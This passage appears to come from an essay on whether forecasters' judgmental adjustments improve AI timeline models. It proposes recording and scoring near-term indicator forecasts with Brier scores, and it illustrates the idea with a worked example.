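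Evidence about forecasts for next month also gives little support to adjusting a predicted date that is five or twenty years away. Adjustment helped economists most one quarter ahead, when they had fresh data, and seemed to help less after a year or two. In McNees's figures, adjusted forecasts of unemployment five to eight quarters ahead had typical errors 21% to 42% larger than those of an unadjusted statistical model.

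The largest difference is in feedback, because a sales forecaster sees hundreds of outcomes a year, whereas a timeline modeler waits years for one. Lifland's April 2025 adjustment, for example, can be read as a move from December 2028 to mid-2030. On that reading, it will have brought his median closer to the actual date if a superhuman coder arrives after about September 2029, halfway between the two dates. But that one result would be almost no evidence of whether he is good at adjusting models, just as one month's sales are little evidence of a planner's skill.

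Frequent feedback alone isn't enough, however. After the manufacturers' forecasters had moved a forecast in the wrong direction, a third of their adjustments in the next period were also wrong. Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies effectively recorded why its staff had made each adjustment, although 69% of the firms in a separate survey claimed to do so. In economics, *Modeling Judgment in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2021) describes a related problem: usually only the final forecast is available, so when it is wrong, an analyst can't tell whether to fix the model, the judgment or both.

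### A test on near-term indicators

Timeline modelers could do better than this with little extra work. Their models already project quantities that change every few months, such as time horizons, coding uplift, the leading company's revenue and how much AI is speeding up research. On the day of publication, they could save the code and parameters, and record the model's distribution for each of these quantities three, six and twelve months ahead. Each author could also record an adjusted distribution and a sentence explaining the change. Anyone could then score both distributions against the outcomes as they arrived.

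AI Futures Project publishes both model forecasts and judgment-adjusted forecasts for its milestones, but it doesn't do so systematically for near-term quantities. If Lifland or Halstead had stated their own probability of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026, there would now be one data point on whether their judgment improved on the model's 4% estimate.

For yes-or-no questions, a simple method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower is better. If the model gives 70% and the author states 60%, then:

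| Result | Model's score | Author's score |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Suppose events of this kind happen 60% of the time, exactly as the author predicted. The author's average score is then 0.24 and the model's is 0.25. That difference is so small compared with the luck in each question that showing it with reasonable confidence would take nearly 400 independent questions. If the model had given 90% instead of 70%, about 40 would be enough.

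A single author with four indicators will therefore need many years to find out whether small adjustments improve the forecasts. The indicators also aren't independent, since all of them depend partly on effective compute. Pooling results from many modelers would help, as would scoring full distributions, because those scores reflect how far off a forecast was. The test could still detect a large and persistent error fairly soon, such as an author always expecting slower progress than occurs.

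It should include a third forecast that continues the recent trend. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate than either the software or the staff. Without that comparison, a modeler whose adjustments improved on the model might not notice that the model wasn't worth using.

Authors would also have to say what their adjustments imply in order to take the test. If someone moves a date later because of a possible data shortage, they should be able to say which indicator will slow down and by when. If they don't expect the shortage to matter before 2030, the adjustment implies nothing about the near term and can't be tested this way. Someone who fears unknown errors should give a wider distribution for every indicator, and would score worse if the model turned out to be accurate.

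The current forecasts assume no deliberate slowdowns, so if a company paused training, the forecasters would have to decide whether the affected questions still count. It would be much better to set a rule in advance, before anyone knows whose score would benefit.

Good scores on these indicators would not show that the final date is right. Kokotajlo's simple model uses both the growth rate of coding uplift and the level of uplift that an Automated Coder requires. A few quarters of data can test the growth rate, but the required level will remain a guess until AI gets close to it. An adjustment that corrects a wrong guess about that level could improve the final date more than any other adjustment without improving the score on any indicator.
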